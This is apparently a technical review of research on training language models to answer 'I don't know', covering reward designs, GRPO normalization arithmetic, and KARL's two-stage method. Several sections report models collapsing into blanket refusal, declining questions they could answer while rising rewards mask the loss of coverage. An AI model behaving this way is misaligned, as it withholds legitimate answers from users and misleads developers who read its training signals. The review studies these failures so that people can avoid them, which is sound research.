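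The three-way reward still produced a negative net score in five of sixteen cases across both models and both retrieval settings, including all four on MuSiQue. These scores were much better than the untrained models' scores, which ranged from −51 to −69 on MuSiQue. Without documents, Qwen's accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 7.9% to 3.6%, and its error rate fell from 76.7% to 5.3% because it declined about 91% of the questions. Its net score was −1.7, slightly worse than declining every question.

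The three-way reward also reduces correct answers more when a model has no documents to consult. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Qwen without retrieval answered 18.6% of questions correctly after training with the three-way reward, compared with 22.7% before training and 28.6% after binary training. Its error rate was 12.9%, compared with 61.4% before training and 70.6% after binary training. A user who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer the binary version.

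### Teaching abstention by example

Developers can also teach a model to abstain by showing it examples. In their version of R-Tuning, an earlier method, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed the reference answer to "I don't know" if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on the edited set. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) instead uses the model's own written reasoning. It trains the model on responses that end in "I don't know" for questions it never got right, and in the correct answer for the rest.

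R-Tuning's effects varied widely. Llama still answered most questions on CRAG, but Qwen without retrieval declined about 79% of questions across the four benchmarks, and its accuracy fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. Declining so often gave it a higher net score than the three-way reward on NaturalQuestions and MuSiQue, although its scores there were also slightly below zero. RFT had a smaller effect, raising Qwen's accuracy without retrieval by one percentage point, and the error rate was still 48%.

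Training on examples and training with rewards differed most on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, which were unlike anything in the training data. Before either kind of training, the model got 83.0% right. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, so it had evidently learned to decline far more than questions about facts it didn't know. After training with the three-way reward, it declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

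Wei and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches. They used the 256 samples to identify questions the model didn't know, and on those gave 1 point for abstaining and −1 for anything else, including a correct answer. This helped with the binary reward, raising Llama's average net score with retrieval from 4.5 to 11.7 and lowering its error rate from 47.7% to 38.3%. With the three-way reward, the net score fell from 25.6 to 23.2 and the error rate barely changed, so the drop came mostly from fewer correct answers. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the labels, which describe what the model knew before training and go out of date as it learns.

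Fixed data may also explain the weak results of DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses collected in advance. In these pairs, the better response was "I don't know" for questions the model didn't know and the correct answer for the rest. After DPO, Llama's average net score was −10.1. Collecting new pairs and training again raised it to 12.6 by the third round, but it dropped to −2.0 in the fourth. Llama scored 25.6 when trained with the three-way reward, which was applied to fresh responses throughout training.

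### Changing the reward for abstaining

If the threshold formula holds in training, a developer could set how cautious a model is by changing only the reward for abstaining. When a correct answer earns 1 and an error −1, an abstention reward of r puts the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, it abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was 68%, 74% and 76%.

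Abstention therefore changed in the expected direction, but by less than such different thresholds would suggest. This may be because their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the changed reward in any group without all three outcomes. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they compare the models by net score, which also gives 0 for abstaining. If the test gave 0.5 instead, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. If the test gave −0.5, the model trained with 0 would still score higher, by 25.2 to 23.1, so the best value for training isn't always the one used in the test.

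*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the abstention reward for two other models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) varied the error penalty instead, and one of its experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same dataset. Putting both on the threshold scale makes them roughly comparable. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of questions the model declined and the second is its selective accuracy. The column headings show how often each model was right when it answered every question.

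| Threshold | Granite 2B (47% right) | Qwen 4B (68% right) | Qwen 1.7B (50% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0%, 49% | 0%, 61% | – |
| 37.5% | 7%, 50% | 7%, 64% | – |
| 50% | 78%, 71% | 16%, 67% | 46%, 59% |
| 65% | 100%, none answered | 41%, 82% | – |
| 67% | – | – | 79%, 76% |
| 83% | – | – | 93%, 87% |

At the same 50% threshold, the three models declined 78%, 16% and 46% of the questions. Some of this variation is appropriate, since a model that knows less should decline more. Prompts and training settings also differed, and Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences in their results mean little.

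But Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is too large to dismiss, and it happened as the threshold passed the model's average accuracy. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) offers an explanation. A training step on one question also affects how readily the model abstains on others, so early in training the choice between answering and abstaining depends heavily on which earns more reward on average. If p is the model's average accuracy when it answers, answering earns more as long as λ is below p/(1 − p). This is the usual threshold rule with the average p in place of the probability q for each question.

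They tested the rule on grade-school math with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which correctly solved 70% of the training problems it answered. The model should therefore switch from answering to abstaining at a penalty of about 2.3. In every run with a smaller penalty, the model was still answering more than 20% of the problems at the end of training. A larger penalty doesn't always make a model stop answering, because the model's accuracy can rise during training. In some of their experiments on other tasks, accuracy rose fast enough to keep models answering even though the penalty was slightly above the switching point when training began.

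Granite and Qwen 4B both fit this account well. Qwen 4B still answered most questions at a threshold just below its average accuracy. Qwen 1.7B changed more gradually. At a threshold of 83%, far above its average accuracy, it still answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right, so it had learned to pick out some questions it could answer correctly. At 91% it abstained on 99.6% of the questions, which is perhaps reasonable because it never reached that accuracy at any other setting.

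The starting model can matter as much as the reward. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it initially abstained only 0.03% of the time. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% right and never abstained. When they first used a form of R-Tuning and then trained with the same reward, it abstained on 81% of the problems and got 9% right. The threshold was 37.5% in both cases, so a model that could learn to solve two thirds of the problems should have declined relatively few.

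### Changing the penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each error penalty, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their main tests used logic puzzles and the harder MATH problems. On MATH, they trained Qwen3.5-4B and had each model try each of 2,538 problems 16 times. They also checked how the model trained without a penalty did on the problems that the others usually declined.

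| Penalty λ | Threshold | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Unpenalized model's accuracy on declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 75.2% |

In every row with a penalty, selective accuracy is above the threshold and accuracy on the declined problems is below it. At λ = 1, the model declined harder problems, which the unpenalized model solved only a third of the time, compared with 88.5% for all problems.

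Averages like these can still hide bad decisions. The 75.2% in the last row probably combines problems that the unpenalized model nearly always solves with others that it nearly always fails, and abstaining on the easy ones loses points even at λ = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues found a logic puzzle that the unpenalized model solved on every attempt, but on which the model trained at λ = 10 abstained 72% of the time.

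The middle penalties also produced very similar models. Selective accuracy rose by less than a percentage point between λ = 1 and λ = 5, although the threshold rose from 50% to 83%. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored all the models at λ = 2, the model trained at λ = 1 was narrowly best, and when they scored them at λ = 5, the model trained at λ = 2 was best. Training with a large penalty brought a clear advantage only when they scored the models at λ = 10, with 0.39 points per problem compared with 0.28 for the next best model. A developer who is unsure whether an error does two or five times as much harm as a correct answer does good may not lose much by training with the wrong penalty.

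Results varied more on the puzzles, in which the model must work out who is lying. Selective accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 84% without a penalty to 95% at λ = 1 and over 99% at λ = 10, but at λ = 20 the model declined every puzzle. The written reasoning suggests that the penalty changed how long the models kept trying. In 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions, the model cited time or effort, and in one case it stopped a step before the solution. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told the model to abstain if it couldn't finish within a length limit. The threshold formula assumes that the model already has a best answer with some probability q of being right. On a puzzle, q depends on how much work the model has done, so abstaining may be the right choice at the point where the model stops, even if it should have kept working.

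### One model or several

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random and stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained with the average penalty of 3.6. Wu and colleagues' random thresholds failed in a similar way, but their algorithm divided by the standard deviation and this one didn't. Removing that division evidently isn't always enough, and He and colleagues' gradual rescaling of the rewards may have contributed more to their success than the change to the algorithm.

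Mohamadi and colleagues also combine several models in a cascade, where the most cautious model tries each problem first and each abstention passes the problem to the next most cautious. On MATH, a cascade of all five models got 90.0% of the problems right and 10.0% wrong, averaging 1.6 attempts per problem. Asking the unpenalized model four times and taking the most common answer gave almost the same result, 90.2% right and 9.7% wrong, so the cascade mainly saved computation.

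The cascade's benefit is less clear when the system is meant to abstain. Without the unpenalized model at the end, the cascade got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The single model trained at λ = 1 got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong. At a penalty of 1, the net scores are 81.7 for the cascade's four models and 81.4 for the single model.

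## How group-relative normalization changes the penalty

TruthRL's abstention reward may have had less effect than expected because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The full formula for a response's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on a similar scale, so questions with large penalties don't dominate training. It also removes much of the information that the penalty was supposed to provide.

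### A group of eight responses

Suppose a model gives two correct answers, two wrong answers and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1/0.71, or +1.41, each wrong answer −1.41, and each abstention 0. With a penalty of 3, the mean falls to −0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 1.5. An abstention still earns 0 points, but 0 is now above the mean, so training reinforces abstaining.

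| Penalty λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −1.67 | +0.33 |
| 9 | +0.74 | −1.72 | +0.49 |

The advantages have the right signs. Half of the answers are correct, which is exactly at the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1 and below the 75% threshold for a penalty of 3. But the sizes of the advantages hardly reflect the penalty. Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 triples the points lost for an error but moves the error's advantage only from −1.67 to −1.72, and no penalty can push it past −1.73 in this group. As the penalty grows, the advantages of correct answers and abstentions approach the same value, about 0.58, so with a very large penalty, training barely favors a correct answer over "I don't know".

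An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when λ times the number of errors exceeds the number of correct answers. Wei and colleagues sorted TruthRL's groups by a simpler test, calling a group "pro-abstention" if it contained only errors and abstentions, and "anti-abstention" if it contained abstentions and at least one correct answer. Under the three-way reward, the share of abstentions rose during training in pro-abstention groups and fell in anti-abstention groups.

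The anti-abstention label is too broad, though. Because TruthRL's penalty is 1, GRPO discourages abstaining only when a group has more correct answers than errors. A group with one correct answer, three errors and four abstentions is labeled anti-abstention, but each of its abstentions has an advantage of +0.38.

### Why the size of the penalty cancels

The penalty cancels in any group with only two different rewards. Suppose that k of the G responses earn the higher reward, the rest earn the lower one, and the two rewards differ by d. The mean is then kd/G above the lower reward, and the standard deviation is d√(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of √((G − k)/k) for the higher reward and −√(k/(G − k)) for the lower one, neither of which depends on d.

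In a group with one error and seven abstentions, the error has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 100. A single correct answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of +√7. On a question that it always gets wrong, the model therefore learns to abstain no faster with a penalty of 9 than with a penalty of 1.

This also moves the abstention threshold. If a group contains a single answer, and that answer has probability q of being correct, its average advantage is

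q√7 − (1 − q)√7 = (2q − 1)√7,

which is positive when q is above 50%. At q = 0.7 and a penalty of 3, an answer loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. But its average advantage is +1.06, so training makes it more likely. GRPO has in effect replaced the penalty of 3 with a penalty of 1.

Groups with only one answer and the rest abstentions are common once a model rarely answers a question. If it answers 5% of the time and responses are sampled in groups of eight, about 83% of the groups with any answers have exactly one.

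### Where the threshold moves

In an August 2026 preprint, Che and colleagues worked out how the effect depends on the answer rate, which is how often the model answers a given question instead of abstaining. They place the change near a rate of 1/G, where G is the group size. At that rate, which is 12.5% for groups of eight and about 1.6% for groups of 64, a group contains one answer on average.

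Well below that rate, nearly every group has at most one answer, and the effective penalty is 1. Well above it, a large group contains enough answers for its mean and standard deviation to settle near their expected values, and the threshold returns to its designed value. Even then, increasing the penalty strengthens the push towards abstaining far less than it would without normalization. For a question with q = 0.3, raising the penalty from 1 to 50 would make the push about 87 times stronger without normalization, but only about twice as strong with normalization in groups of 256.

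A penalty of 4.5 puts the designed threshold at 82%. For a question with q between 50% and 82%, training then lowers the model's answer rate if it is high and raises it if it is low. These effects balance at an answer rate proportional to 1/G, so the group size influences how often the model answers these questions more than the penalty does. If training on one question didn't affect any other, the model would eventually always abstain below 50%, answer occasionally between 50% and 82%, and always answer above 82%.

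Che and colleagues say that normalization thereby causes the hallucinations that the penalty was meant to prevent. This seems too strong for large groups, because a model that answers a question only 2% or 4% of the time makes few errors on it. It makes none if the developer has it always give its most likely response, which is to abstain.

Small groups are more of a problem. The next table applies the same arithmetic to groups of eight, on a question where each answer has a 70% chance of being correct. It shows the combined advantage of all the answers in a group, averaged over the possible mixes of right and wrong answers. A positive number means training makes answering more likely.

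| Answers in the group | λ = 3 (threshold 75%) | λ = 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.06 | +1.06 |
| 2 | +0.81 | +0.56 |
| 3 | +0.57 | +0.10 |
| 4 | +0.38 | −0.20 |
| 5 | +0.25 | −0.34 |
| 6 | +0.16 | −0.33 |
| 7 | +0.10 | −0.19 |

The model should abstain at both penalties, so every number should be negative. At a penalty of 9, the pushes towards answering and abstaining balance when the model answers about 47% of the time with groups of eight, compared with about 4% with groups of 64. At a penalty of 3, every number is positive, so training pushes the model towards always answering a question it should always decline. The mean and standard deviation of a group of eight are unstable because the group is so small, so the threshold can move even for a model that answers often.

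### Testing the predictions

To check the theory, Che and colleagues froze the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained only a head with four parameters. The head computes a probability of answering from the model's relative preference for two tokens, one that begins an answer and one that refuses. They used questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions, and based the rewards on answers they had generated and graded in advance. They varied the answer rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with group sizes of 64 and 256 and penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

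| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent relating the push to the answer rate, with normalization, above 1/G | 0.5 | 0.507 |
| The same exponent when only the mean is subtracted | 1 | 0.951 |
| Ratio of the answer rates at which the change occurs, for groups of 64 and 256 | about 4 | 3.79 |

The exponents describe how quickly the push weakens as answers become rarer. If the answer rate falls by a factor of 100, the push becomes about 10 times weaker with normalization and 100 times weaker without it. Below the change, at every answer rate Che and colleagues tried, the size of the penalty made no difference beyond the tolerance they had set.

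These results confirm the arithmetic on real questions, which vary widely in how likely they are to be answered correctly. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, where every parameter can change and an update on one question affects the answers to others. Che and colleagues also trained whole models, but with an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so those runs don't test the change at 1/G.

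The best evidence from whole models comes from He and colleagues, who found that restoring the division made a model's abstention rates almost identical at different stated thresholds. This supports the cancellation, but it doesn't show at what answer rate the cancellation becomes dominant. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL's good results don't contradict the theory, because TruthRL's penalty was already 1, the same as the effective penalty under normalization.

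### Discarding groups with equal rewards

At an answer rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight and 77.4% of groups of 256 contain only abstentions, and these groups have no effect on training. DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups whose rewards differ.

DAPO's filtering doesn't restore the penalty, because it leaves the advantages in the remaining groups unchanged. A lone error among abstentions still has an advantage of −√7, a lone correct answer still has +√7, and the threshold is still 50%. The model also learns no more from each response it generates. At an answer rate of 0.1%, DAPO has to sample about 125 groups of eight to find one that contains an answer. It makes one large update from that group, while GRPO would have spread the same total effect over 125 smaller updates.

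Che and colleagues prove that the rewards have the same expected effect per generated response under both methods, whatever the penalty, group size or answer rate. Exact calculations agree with this to six significant figures. They couldn't run the comparison on their real questions, because the frozen model nearly always answered or nearly always abstained on each one, and the filter used up its sampling budget at the first step. The proof doesn't cover DAPO's other changes, to clipping and token weighting.

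The filter weakens a KL anchor because the anchor acts once per update, and DAPO makes far fewer updates from the same number of responses. This matters little in practice, since the published version of DAPO has no KL term.

### Subtracting the mean without dividing

Some algorithms restore the designed threshold by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group's mean reward, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

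When one response answers, seven abstain, and the penalty is 3, Dr. GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of +0.875 and an error −2.625. RLOO gives them +1 and −3. Both methods count an error three times as much as a correct answer, so the average advantage is zero at q = 75%, as intended. With either method, every number in the table for groups of eight would be negative.

The disadvantage is that large penalties now produce large updates. With a penalty of 9, for example, Dr. GRPO gives the lone error an advantage of −7.875. This problem led He and colleagues to rescale the rewards during training. The push to answer also weakens when answers are rare, so a model that has almost stopped answering a question it knows will recover slowly. An algorithm with the right threshold for each question can still produce a model that drifts toward refusing everything. This happened in Che and colleagues'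 whole-model runs, which used RLOO.

### Reweighting the abstentions

*TIAR* (Trajectory-Informed Advantage Reweighting; Pan, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) starts from TruthRL's rewards of 1, 0 and −1. It keeps the division by the standard deviation, then adjusts the advantage of abstentions. It estimates how hard the question is for the model from p̂, the share of the group's attempted answers that are correct. A trajectory is one sampled response.

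Pan and colleagues argue that the reward for abstaining should be 1 − 2p̂ instead of a constant 0, where p̂ is the fraction of attempted answers in the group that are right. Abstaining would earn 1 point if every attempted answer was wrong, 0 if half were right, and −1 if all were right. But using this reward in GRPO's formula changes the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the advantages of the other responses. Pan and colleagues call this the coupling problem. TIAR avoids it by calculating the advantages with the usual rewards and then adding 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of the abstentions.

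Here are the results for a group with one correct answer, three errors and four abstentions, where p̂ is 25%:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| Abstention reward changed before normalization | +1.26 | −1.26 | +0.63 |
| TIAR | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.88 |

When a hard question gets only one correct answer, changing the reward before normalization reduces that answer's advantage by a third. When Pan and colleagues trained a model this way, its average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%, and its abstention F1 rose only from 72.5 to 72.6. Abstention F1 combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

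Pan and colleagues object that TruthRL's reward fixes the threshold at 50% regardless of how difficult the question is, but the adjustment they make in TIAR changes sign at the same point. It strengthens the incentive to abstain below 50% and to answer above it, without moving the threshold. TIAR as tested therefore doesn't solve the problem that Che and colleagues describe, which arises only when the penalty isn't 1. An adjustment that reflected a larger penalty might avoid the effect of normalization, since it would be applied after the division, but Pan and colleagues didn't try one.

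The TIAR experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, trained on 656 questions from CRAG for 20 steps with groups of eight. Both models were then tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that includes questions with false premises, missing context or no known answer. With Llama, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Average accuracy was 72.6% for TIAR and 72.7% for TruthRL. The TruthRL figure is hard to reconcile with the 67.1% average accuracy that the paper reports for it elsewhere.

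Pan and colleagues also report the best abstention F1 in five of six categories, but this holds only if ties count as wins and a win with either base model is enough. On the dataset chosen to represent questions with unknown answers, TIAR raised Llama's F1 from 95.8 to 97.9 but lowered Qwen's from 85.2 to 79.3.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the results at different adjustment strengths suggest that runs may differ a lot. On FreshQA, which has questions about changing facts, Llama's accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at three tenths of full strength, 56% at half strength and 55% at full strength. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small adjustment destabilizes training. The drop could also be due to chance, and if so, the gains of a point or two over TruthRL may be too.

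### What the theory leaves out

Che and colleagues assume that a response begins with a clear choice between answering and refusing, and that the advantage acts directly on the probability of that choice. They list several practical features of GRPO that their analysis omits, including the random variation from sampling individual tokens.

Clipping can also limit how much an advantage changes the model. TruthRL's version of GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the model generated the responses, and stops discouraging one whose probability has fallen by 20%. When an update reaches these limits, a larger advantage doesn't move the model any further. Clipping could therefore weaken the effect of a lone answer's √7 advantage, or of a large penalty under Dr. GRPO.

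Many implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the penalty doesn't cancel exactly. The difference is tiny unless the rewards in a group are very close together.

Length normalization could matter more. TruthRL's formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a longer response has less weight. Suppose a model's wrong answers are on average twice as long as its correct ones. The token that commits the model to answering then counts half as much when the answer is wrong. For a lone answer among abstentions, the effective penalty would be about 0.5 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 33%. If wrong answers were shorter than correct ones, the threshold would rise above 50%.

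## Collapse into blanket refusal and rewards adjusted to prevent it

Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the designed threshold for each question, but a model trained this way can still learn to refuse everything. Che and colleagues explore why with a simulated test. On half of the questions, the model has a 90% chance that its best answer is correct, and on the other half it has a 20% chance. The model loses 4.5 points for each error, so the threshold for answering is 82%.

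A rational test-taker who can tell easy questions from hard ones answers the easy ones, gaining an average of 0.45 points on each, and declines the hard ones, where answering would lose 3.4. A language model usually starts by answering nearly everything, which on this test loses an average of about 1.5 points per question. Training can cut this loss quickly by making the model less willing to answer any question, so it starts declining easy questions along with hard ones. Once it rarely answers, it gets almost no feedback that could teach it to tell them apart.

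In their analysis, this collapse requires three conditions. First, answering every question must lose points on average, which happens when the model's average accuracy is below the threshold. (Bottman and Oblomkov's switching point for grade-school math follows from the same condition.) Second, the questions must share the parameters that control whether the model answers. Third, the model must choose whether to abstain during training, rather than have someone apply a cutoff to its answers afterwards. If the penalty in the example is 1, the average accuracy of 55% is above the 50% threshold, and the simulated model learns the best policy.

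### The gate equation

Che and colleagues treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. For a single question, training moves the gate as follows:

dv/dt = σ′(v) × [m(q) − β(v − v₀)]

- v determines how likely the model is to answer. The probability is σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which is 88% at v = 2, 50% at v = 0 and about 0.1% at v = −7.
- dv/dt is the rate at which v changes during training.
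- m(q) = (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected score for answering.
- β is the weight of the KL anchor, and v₀ is the value of v before training.
- σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is the slope of the curve σ. It is 0.25 at v = 0 but only about 0.001 at v = −7.

The expression in brackets determines whether v rises or falls. The reward pushes v up if q is above the threshold and down if it is below, while the anchor pulls v back towards v₀. If every question had its own v, they would balance at v = v₀ + m(q)/β. With a small β, that point is far above zero for questions worth answering and far below zero for the others, so the model would follow the rational rule.

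But a model can't adjust v separately for each question. In the simulation, v = c₀ + c₄φ, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1 that varies by question, while c₀ and c₄ are the same for all questions. Losses on the hard questions outweigh gains on the easy ones, so training lowers c₀, and v falls for every question. To keep v high on only the easy questions, training would have to make v depend more on φ. Those updates also contain the factor σ′(v), which makes them over a hundred times smaller at v = −7 than at v = 2.

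Developers use the KL anchor to prevent such drift, but its pull is multiplied by the same factor. For a model that started at v = 2, the pull is about 60 times weaker at v = −7 than at v = 0, even though the model has moved more than four times as far from its starting point.

The anchor doesn't penalize total refusal much either. If a model answered 99.9% of the time before training, the KL divergence for never answering is about 6.9. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.07 points per question, much less than the 1.5 points that refusing saves in the example. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. Calculating the divergence in the opposite direction, which standard reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't do, would keep the model from refusing everything, because the penalty would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero.

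As coverage disappears, the average reward rises from well below zero toward zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The training curve therefore looks like steady progress unless the developer also plots coverage. In the simulation with the clearest confidence signal, the best policy answers 47% of the questions and scores about 0.2 points per question. After 10,000 units of training time, the trained model answers nothing and scores 0 when it always takes the more likely of its two options.

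The model can eventually recover. Its few remaining answers gradually shift towards easy questions, and once they earn points on average, training starts to favour answering again. Recovery time depends heavily on the penalty. With the clearest signal, raising the penalty from 4 to 4.5 increased it from about 7,400 units of training time to more than 10 million.

### Collapse in full language models

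Che and colleagues then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions that the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. Each response had to start with either a token that began an answer or one that refused and ended the response, so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model. They used the RLOO algorithm, so normalization couldn't have caused a collapse.

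They tracked 500 separate questions on which the model was highly accurate. In all three runs, which used different random seeds, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model retained the answers throughout training, and was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to respond.

A control run for each seed kept the same questions, anchor and random numbers, but removed the effect of the rewards on the hard questions. In these runs, the median probability of answering was 1.000 at every check, so the rewards on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed batch of questions was 0 in the collapsed model and 108 in the control. The anchor's gradient in the collapsed model was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theory predicts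 a tiny but nonzero reward gradient. The measured value was probably zero because no response in the batch was an answer, so all earned the same reward.

Che and colleagues ran the larger Qwen2.5-7B only once. Even before training, it answered just 51% of the questions it could answer when it was also given the option to refuse. It collapsed by step 10, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, while the control rose to 0.93 within ten steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the collapsed model's median probability of answering recovered to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still declined these questions 35% of the time on average. Few developers would wait that long to see whether a model recovers, and the TIAR experiments lasted only 20 steps.

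The experiments show that collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would be a losing strategy. They also made the model choose between answering and refusing in its first token, whereas models normally refuse in free-form text, sometimes after reasoning about the question. All the runs used one family of models. The control kept the anchor unchanged, so we don't know whether a stronger anchor would have helped. Their proof doesn't cover a standard language model, in which answers and refusals share parameters. In the simulations, a gate whose confidence signal had no upper or lower limit escaped the collapse and reached the best policy.

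Still, the condition that answering loses points may often hold. Most models in the first AA-Omniscience results scored below zero. Che and colleagues argue that penalizing errors on such questions in training would initially push those models towards blanket refusal, if their refusals follow a sharp confidence threshold. But AA-Omniscience is unusually difficult, and a developer could choose easier training questions.

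### Why TruthRL didn't collapse

TruthRL's three-way reward greatly reduced errors without making its models refuse everything. Che and colleagues give two possible reasons. The reward's penalty is 1, which normalization leaves unchanged, and the training questions may not have met the condition for collapse, since a model with retrieved documents can answer more of them correctly. They add that where the condition did hold, a rising average reward wouldn't show that the model had avoided collapse, because the reward also rises during a collapse.

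Llama's results on CRAG, the benchmark that supplied TruthRL's training questions, partly support this account. With retrieved documents, the untrained model got slightly more test questions right than wrong, so answering gained slightly more points than it lost. Without documents, it got slightly more wrong than right, so answering everything would probably have lost points. Yet after training it still answered about 55% of the questions. Perhaps the average loss was so small that a modest improvement in accuracy during training removed it.

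The same reward did cause a collapse when the model's initial average score was further below zero. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, where it initially answered 38.7% of questions correctly and 55.3% incorrectly. The paper compared a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else with TruthRL's rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

With the binary reward, abstention soon fell to zero and accuracy rose steadily. With the three-way reward, abstention rose rapidly and accuracy fell early in training at all three batch sizes tested (64, 128 and 256). At a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so the model stopped learning.

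Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". They sampled a group of eight responses to each question from two untrained models. Among the groups that could affect abstention, the most common kind contained only errors and abstentions. In those groups, GRPO reinforces abstaining whenever it earns more than an error. Reinforcing abstention is reasonable when every answer the model attempted was wrong. It becomes a trap only if the model also learns to abstain on other questions, as in Che and colleagues' account.

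### KARL's reward and its two stages

TruthRL tried labelling in advance the questions that a model didn't know, but the labels went out of date as the model learned. KARL instead re-estimates whether the model can solve a question from each group of responses during training, and counts the question as solvable if at least one response is correct.

| Group | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
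| At least one correct answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct answer | – | +1 | −1 |

KARL acts like a binary reward on questions the model can sometimes answer, and credits abstention on the rest. TIAR instead uses the share of attempted answers that are correct.

Because of GRPO's normalization, this changes less than the table suggests. In any group with only two kinds of response, KARL and the fixed three-way reward produce the same advantages. They differ only when a group contains a correct answer, an error and an abstention. With one correct answer, three errors and four abstentions, for example, the advantages are:

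| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-way | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| KARL | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

KARL discourages abstaining here, while the fixed reward encourages it. But He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare in their experiments, so changing the reward may not be enough to prevent collapse into blanket refusal.

Gao and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the exploration stage, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 or 0 and the other half use KARL's reward. The binary reward gives no advantage to abstentions in groups without a correct answer, which weakens the early incentive to abstain. In the calibration stage, every question uses KARL's reward, so the model learns to abstain on questions it still repeatedly gets wrong. They trained on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, with groups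 of eight, and switched stages halfway through.

Early in training, accuracy rose about as fast as with the binary reward at all three batch sizes, and the model abstained much more often. The next table shows the final results for KARL and the fixed three-way reward. TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions, BioASQ biomedical ones, and ARC-Challenge multiple-choice ones. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the error penalty at which the two methods would have the same net score. KARL scores higher at any smaller penalty.

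| Model and test | Fixed: right, wrong | KARL: right, wrong | Penalty for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NaturalQuestions | 34.9%, 11.5% | 42.7%, 16.7% | 1.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 61.4%, 6.3% | 67.9%, 8.6% | 2.8 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 39.0%, 4.0% | 57.7%, 9.5% | 3.4 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 71.9%, 10.0% | 80.0%, 10.9% | 9.0 |
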